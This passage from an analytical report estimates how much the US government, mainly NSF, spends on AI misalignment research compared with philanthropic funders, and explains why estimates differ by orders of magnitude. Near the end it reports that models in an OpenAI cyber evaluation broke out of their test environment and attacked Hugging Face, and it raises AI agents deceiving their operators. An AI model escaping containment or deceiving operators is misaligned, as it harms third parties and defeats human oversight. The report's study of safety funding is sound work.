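The study also puts itemised grants for interpretability at roughly $1 million, and argues that there is far more research on the topic than this funding would suggest. That total is too low to use. McAleese lists a single Open Philanthropy grant of $2.6 million to EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, for interpretability in November 2023. The Federation's sample implies nearly $7 million a year at CISE, though much of that concerns explaining narrow models to users. The study puts grants with mixed purposes in a separate category of $83.6 million,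 which may include more interpretability work. It also counts venture capital separately, such as the $50 million invested in the interpretability startup Goodfire. Comparing the CISE figure with the study's $1 million would suggest that NSF pays for nearly all interpretability research, which is clearly false.

### How philanthropy's growth changes the denominator

Philanthropic funding has grown so much since 2023 that McAleese's denominator is out of date. A bulletin from August 2026 lists what the main funders of AI safety gave in 2025 and what its compiler expects them to give in 2026. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025.

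| Funder | 2025 ($M) | 2026, expected ($M) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 |
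| Manifund | 6 | 6 |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 4 |
| Total (calculated) | 541 | 1,780 |

Two small funds totaling about $13 million are left out because their amounts are rough annual guesses. Coefficient Giving's $400 million in 2025 is more than the July study's total for government funding over several years. Philanthropic funding was therefore well above government funding in 2025, whether or not it had fallen below it earlier.

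The 2026 column is a forecast, and parts of it are weak. The compiler estimated Longview's $350 million by doubling the first-half growth in a running total on its website. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is a guess at how much of its planned giving will go to AI safety, which the foundation defines to include biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. Some money appears in more than one row because funders give to each other. Even the firmer entries include some spending on other causes. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* sorted the 89 organisations that the Survival and Flourishing Fund supported in 2025 and assigned about 86% of roughly $34 million to AI, or $29 million (calculated), compared with the bulletin's $35 million.

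Errors of that size hardly affect the comparison with 2023. The next table keeps academic research, including the NSF programme, at $11 million and company spending at $32 million, and changes only the philanthropic funding.

| Year | Philanthropy ($M) | Companies ($M) | Academic research ($M) | Academic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 80.3 | 32 | 11 | 8.9% |
| 2025 | 541 | 32 | 11 | 1.9% |
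| 2026, expected | 1,780 | 32 | 11 | 0.6% |

The share falls by a factor of about 15 without any change in academic or federal spending. To keep the share at 9% in 2026, the $11 million would have to grow to about $177 million. The NSF programme still provides roughly $4.3 million of federal money in FY2026, which is 0.2% of the total.

The companies' $32 million is probably far too low for 2026, since it is based on OpenAI and DeepMind each having at most 20 safety researchers. The total also omits non-US governments, and the UK institute alone has a budget of about £50 million a year. Correcting either problem would lower the federal share further.

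Much of the philanthropic money pays for policy work, training and field-building, so a total for research alone would be smaller. If a fifth of the 2026 total were research that passed the aim test (an assumed fraction), the $11 million in federal money would be 2.9% of that smaller total. Applying the same test to the federal money would leave only $0.75 million, or 0.2%.

Estimating total spending from a headcount limits the denominator to research. One 2025 estimate put the number of people doing technical AI safety work at about 600 full-time equivalents. At an assumed $400,000 each, they cost $240 million a year, and adding the $11 million in federal spending gives a federal share of 4.4%. This is more than twice the share for 2025 in the table, mainly because the denominator excludes grants for anything other than technical work. The federal figure still includes all of the NSF programme's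 robustness research, so the share is more likely to be too high than too low.

### Other figures since 2025

There appears to be no other estimate of the US federal share from 2025 or 2026. Existing figures cover either federal spending or total spending, but not both. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts CAISI's operating budget at $15 million and estimates that the centre would need at least $84 million a year for the AI Action Plan's tasks on preparing for advanced AI. The $15 million is more than the $10 million maximum in the FY2026 appropriation, possibly because it includes other NIST money. If every dollar went to misalignment research, $15 million would be 0.8% of the expected philanthropic total for 2026 plus CAISI's own budget, and $84 million would be 4.5% on the same basis (calculated), so both percentages are upper limits for the centre's contribution.

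The Science Philanthropy Alliance's *Science Philanthropy Indicators Report 2026* (2026) gives a benchmark for research in general. In 2024, the federal government provided $63.3 billion for basic and applied research at universities and nonprofit research organisations, half of all support. Philanthropy provided $27.0 billion, or 21%, so there was $2.34 of federal money for every philanthropic dollar. If the whole $11 million is counted as federal, the equivalent figure for AI safety is 14 cents in 2023, and less than one cent on the amounts expected for 2026.

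## Why plausible totals differ by orders of magnitude

Two careful people can estimate NSF's spending on misalignment research and get totals that differ by a factor of several hundred. Their estimates are products of three numbers, whether or not they write them that way:

misalignment spending = AI research dollars × safety share × aim share

An estimate of the total multiplies three numbers. The first is AI spending at whichever agencies the estimator covers. The second, the safety share, is the fraction of that spending in categories such as interpretability or robustness. The third, the aim share, is the fraction of the safety spending that pays for projects aimed at misalignment. Multiplying the three turns moderate disagreements about each into a very large disagreement about the total.

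### A low and a high case for NSF

The low case is based only on CISE's AI budget. The Federation of American Scientists put 2% of that budget under interpretability, and the low case includes 5% of that 2%, the share assumed to be aimed at misalignment. The high case is based on all of NSF's AI spending, roughly $800 million, and includes the full 18% that went to awards with trustworthy AI as at least a partial aim.

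| Quantity | Low case | High case | High ÷ low | Share of the gap (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research dollars | $342 million | $800 million | 2.3 | 14% |
| Safety share | 2% | 18% | 9 | 36% |
| Aim share | 5% (assumed) | 100% | 20 | 50% |
| Misalignment spending | $0.34 million | $144 million | about 420 | 100% |

The last column compares the base-10 logarithms of the three ratios, because the logarithms can be added to get the total gap. They are 0.37, 0.95 and 1.30, which sum to 2.62. If the gap were split in dollars, each step's share would depend on the order of the steps. For example, switching from CISE to all of NSF adds less than $0.5 million if it is the first step, but $82 million if it is the last.

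Half of the gap therefore comes from the dispute over aims. This result depends on the assumed aim share of 5%, which nobody has measured. Three figures suggest a rough range of 0.9% to 9%, though none is a share of interpretability money. In Silva's study, 0.9% of the safety papers were explicitly about topics such as scheming and control. Of the company papers that Delaney and colleagues sorted, 9% were in categories directly about misalignment. One of the 11 projects in the first round of NSF's safety programme (also 9%) passed the aim test. The ratio between the high and low cases would be about 2,300 with an aim share of 0.9% and about 230 with 9%. The aim share is the largest factor unless it is above 11%.

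The inputs also come from different years. The shares describe awards from FY2018 to FY2022, the CISE budget is for FY2024, and the $800 million is a round figure that matches what GovCIO Media reported for FY2023. The mismatch hardly matters for CISE, but replacing the $800 million with NSF's FY2021 total of $702 million would lower the high case to $126 million.

The newest official figure would raise the high case to $174 million, which is 18% of the $965.18 million that NSF's FY2027 request lists for AI in the FY2025 plan. NSF proposes cutting that amount by 32%, to $655.23 million, which is more than would remain if the cut were applied to the older tallies. The high case also depends on the spending category chosen as the base. For FY2024, NSF reported $635.65 million for AI but $1,765.81 million for networking and information technology, a tally that includes CISE's entire budget.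 Using that tally as the base would give a high case of $318 million.

The $800 million probably covers much more than new research grants. GovCIO Media reports that it amounted to about 500 new projects. The average NSF research grant in the FY2025 plan is $192,400 a year for three years, or about $577,000 in all. At that size, 500 grants would cost $289 million. The other $500 million or so presumably went to larger awards, earlier commitments, computing facilities and training.

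Neither case is a good best guess. The low case equals fewer than two average grants a year. The awards to Harvard and the University of Massachusetts Amherst described in the section on Safe Learning-Enabled Systems probably cost more than that. If the first is worth $1 million over four years and the second $500,000 over three (assumed values), they come to about $0.42 million a year. The high case includes research on privacy and fairness, and the full amount of awards in which trustworthiness was only the third aim. A more defensible high case would include only CISE's robustness and interpretability funding, about $27 million a year, which is still about 65 times the assumed annual cost of the two awards.

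### What the product leaves out

The Federation took its shares from a sample of search results, so any errors in the search or sample carry over into the product. If award sizes vary widely, the true interpretability share could be between 0.6% and 6.2%, which would raise or lower the low case by up to about a factor of three. Keyword searches can also overcount or undercount. Bateyko and Levy's raw count, for example, was about 1.6 times too high.

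Removing duplicates can introduce errors too. Two Pentagon awards from the same scheme for multi-university teams each provide $7.5 million over five years, and the University of Maryland takes part in both. *UMD Researcher Helps Lay the Mathematical Foundation* (Ventsias, 2026) describes one, which combines machine learning with logical reasoning. *All AI News and AI Intelligence* describes the other, which studies star-shaped brain cells as models for AI. A program that matched awards by amount, length and university would wrongly delete one.

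Counting a multi-year grant in full in its first year usually makes that year's total too high. This overstates a three-year grant by a factor of three and each of the Maryland awards by a factor of five. The product avoids most of this error because it starts from annual budgets, but a list of new awards does not. In a year with few new grants, the list's total is too low because it leaves out earlier grants that researchers are still working on.

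Co-funding also tends to push totals up. HS Today's *DoD Co-funds Institute to Research the Neural, Biological, and Cognitive Foundations* reports that the Pentagon awarded $10 million for an institute led by Columbia University, as part of a joint award with NSF worth about $20 million over five years. The correct figure is $10 million for the Pentagon's contribution, about $20 million for the government's, or about $4 million for the government's annual cost. Adding the Pentagon's $10 million to the joint total would give about $30 million, which counts the Pentagon's share twice.

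The same applies to the whole set of National AI Research Institutes. According to NITRD, NSF paid $64.4 million of the $118.5 million in FY2023, the Agriculture Department paid $40 million, and the Defense Department, NIST and the Education Department paid the rest. Crediting NSF with the full amount would overstate its contribution by a factor of 1.8. Starting from published papers can make the problem worse. *SoSBench* (2025), a benchmark for safety alignment in six scientific fields, acknowledges grants from the Navy, the Air Force, NSF, DARPA and NASA, along with private money. Counting each of those grants in full would attribute several teams' budgets to one paper.

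Leaving out defence and other agencies makes the total too low. NSF says in *AI Impacts* that it provides roughly 25% of federal support for AI research at American colleges and universities. If the other agencies divided their money as NSF does, the government-wide total would be about four times NSF's. They probably don't, and defence projects are especially hard to sort. The researchers on the Maryland reasoning project want AI systems to be "more reliable, efficient and transparent", so the project fails the aim test but counts under a broad definition. Including it would add $1.5 million a year, more than four times the entire low case for NSF.

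Unrecorded work, such as research by government staff, also makes the total too low, but nobody outside government knows by how much. The official tallies of AI and computing research leave out classified programmes, according to Federal Budget IQ's *Federal AI and IT Research and Development Spending Analysis*. Correcting for unrecorded work adds a sum to the total, while the other corrections multiply it, so this correction matters much more for a small total. The $1 million a year assumed earlier for CAISI's work on misaligned behaviour would nearly quadruple the low case and add less than 1% to the high case.

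The table shows the calculated result of applying each correction separately. The booking row assumes that every award was a new three-year grant, and the co-funding row assumes that a partner paid for half of every award, so these two rows show the largest likely effects.

| Correction | Direction | Low case ($M) | High case ($M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.34 | 144 |
| Search and sampling error in the safety share | Either | 0.11 to 1.1 | 98 to 205 |
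| Three-year grants spread over their terms | Down | 0.11 | 48 |
| Co-funders' half removed | Down | 0.17 | 72 |
| Other agencies added, at four times NSF's amount | Up | 1.4 | 576 |
| In-house work of $1 million added | Up | 1.3 | 145 |

Multiplying both cases by the same number leaves the ratio at 420. Including the in-house work reduces it to about 110. But two estimators rarely make the same corrections. If one reported the low case for CISE and the other applied the 18% share to NITRD's government-wide tally of $3.9 billion, their totals would differ by a factor of about 2,000.

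### Questions that a wide range can answer

A range from $0.3 million to $144 million can still settle any question that has the same answer at both ends, such as whether NSF's misalignment research is small beside all federal AI research. FedScoop reported that the Biden administration requested roughly $3 billion for AI for FY2025, and even the high case is less than 5% of that. Multiplying the high case by four to include other agencies gives $576 million, or 15% of the $3.9 billion tally for FY2024. On these figures, misalignment research is a minor part of federal AI research under any definition, unless other agencies favour safety much more than NSF does or classified programmes contain a great deal of it.

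NSF spends less on misalignment research than the $400 million that Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, gave to the field in 2025. Even the high case for NSF, which uses a much broader definition of safety, is well below that amount.

Other questions have different answers at the two ends. If Congress were considering a new $50 million programme for misalignment research, legislators could not tell from the range whether it would create a field or modestly expand one. The programme would be nearly 150 times NSF's current spending in the low case, but would increase existing spending by only about a third in the high case.

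The range also cannot show whether spending rose between two years. Using the same definition in both years removes most of the factor of 420, but other errors change from year to year. NSF's AI tally rose by 52% between the FY2024 plan and the FY2025 plan, from $635.65 million to $965.18 million, although Congress gave the agency's research account $7,176.5 million in both years. An estimate that multiplies this tally by fixed shares would also rise by 52%, even if NSF funded no additional misalignment projects. Some of the tally's increase may be real growth in AI research, but some may come from managers applying the label to more awards.

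An estimator who relied on NSF's budget labels could report growth while another who counted new grants reported a decline. APS News' *Science Policy News from AIP* (2026) reports that NSF and the NIH were making new awards in 2026 more slowly than in FY2025, a year in which agencies cancelled thousands of grants. The NIH had made about 10,000 awards, compared with around 18,000 by the same point in earlier years.

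The choice of agencies also affects trends. NSF's spending on the AI institutes fell by 19% between FY2023 and FY2024, from $64.4 million to $52.3 million, but the total from all agencies fell by 42%, mostly because the Agriculture Department's contribution dropped from $40 million to $8 million. Part of the difference may also be because NITRD reports actual amounts for FY2023 and enacted amounts for FY2024.

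### Why one strict definition does not settle the matter

If everyone adopted one strict definition and applied the same aim test to the same abstracts, the two largest sources of disagreement would mostly disappear. However, specialists disagree on where a strict definition should draw the line. *AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models* (2024) describes two schemes. One survey, by Ji and colleagues, divides alignment research into robustness, interpretability, control and ethics. Another, from 2022, treats robustness and the monitoring of deployed systems as separate from alignment with human values.

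Under the first scheme, all $27 million of CISE's robustness and interpretability money would count as alignment research, but under the second, at most $7 million would. Kapelko notes that as of 2026 researchers also had no accepted criterion for deciding when interpretability counts as safety work. Part of the difficulty is that the same research can help people detect jailbreaks and construct them.

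Even an agreed definition would be hard for outsiders to apply. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), which models how a regulator might divide computing power among research goals, describes a similar problem. A cloud provider can see whether a customer is training or running a model, but it is harder to tell whether the work is safety or capability research. In 2023, for instance, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured to aligning superintelligent systems. To check whether it kept that promise, an outsider would have needed its internal records and a rule for deciding which projects counted.

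A strict rule also misses relevant research done under a grant for something else. One of the NSF awards that funded *SoSBench* is for an institute on cyber threat intelligence, and an abstract about cyber threats would normally fail the aim test. The benchmark may be more about misuse than about systems with the wrong goals, but a team could just as easily use a cyber defence grant to study whether AI agents deceive their operators. Someone reading only the abstracts would miss that spending.

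Work on containment creates a similar gap. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in a cyber evaluation had broken out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for hosting AI models. Preventing a repeat could mean changing what the models try to do or building a stronger test environment. A security researcher might write an abstract about the stronger environment without mentioning the models' goals. That abstract would fail the aim test, but the project would pass the use test because an operator could use the result to contain a misaligned system.

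Legislators may not fund the narrow category separately either. *Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack*, from the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, urges Congress to pass the Reliable AI Research Act and fund research on "AI assurance", which it defines as a field drawing on interpretability, adversarial robustness and alignment. If, hypothetically, Congress created a $100 million programme on those terms and awards worth a quarter of that passed the aim test, a strict total would include $25 million and a broad one the full $100 million. Both would be accurate, but a reader who saw only the strict total would not know that the government had spent another $75 million on closely related work.

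Strict totals are also less stable than broad ones. One more grant of average size would raise the low case by 56% but the high case by about 0.1%. A strict total is still worth having because it comes closest to answering the question. It is most informative beside a broader total from the same list of awards, which shows how much of the difference comes from borderline projects.

### What an estimate must state

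Readers can compare two estimates only if they know which choices produced each one. Seven pieces of information cover most of the differences.

| Item | What the estimator should state | How much it can change the total |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | The test for each award, including the rules for robustness and interpretability | Up to a factor of 180 between the low and high cases |
| Agencies | Which agencies and directorates, and whether contracts, in-house staff and classified work are included | 2.3 between CISE and all of NSF; about 4 between NSF and all agencies |
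| Years | The fiscal years of the dollars and, separately, of any shares | 1.5 between NSF's AI tallies for FY2024 and FY2025 |
| Type of dollar | Requested, appropriated, obligated or spread over the award's term, and whether cancellations and co-funders' money are removed | 3 for a three-year grant |
| Partial aims | Whether an award with several aims counts in full, in part or not at all | 1.2 to 1.8 between the Federation's figures for primary and partial aims |
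| Reader agreement | How many people sorted the awards, how often they agreed after correcting for chance, and the search's precision and recall | 2.7 in the earlier example of two readers and 100 awards |
| List of awards | Award numbers, amounts and each reader's verdict | Lets others recompute the total under a different rule |

The low case fails on the last two items. Its 5% is an assumption, and nobody sorted awards to produce it, so there is no agreement between readers to report and no list to check. The Federation's published sample is probably too small to measure the share. If half of its 500 awards concerned AI, only about five were on interpretability, and with a true aim share of 5%, there is a 77% chance that none of the five would qualify. Measuring the share would therefore take a list of all of CISE's interpretability awards over several years.
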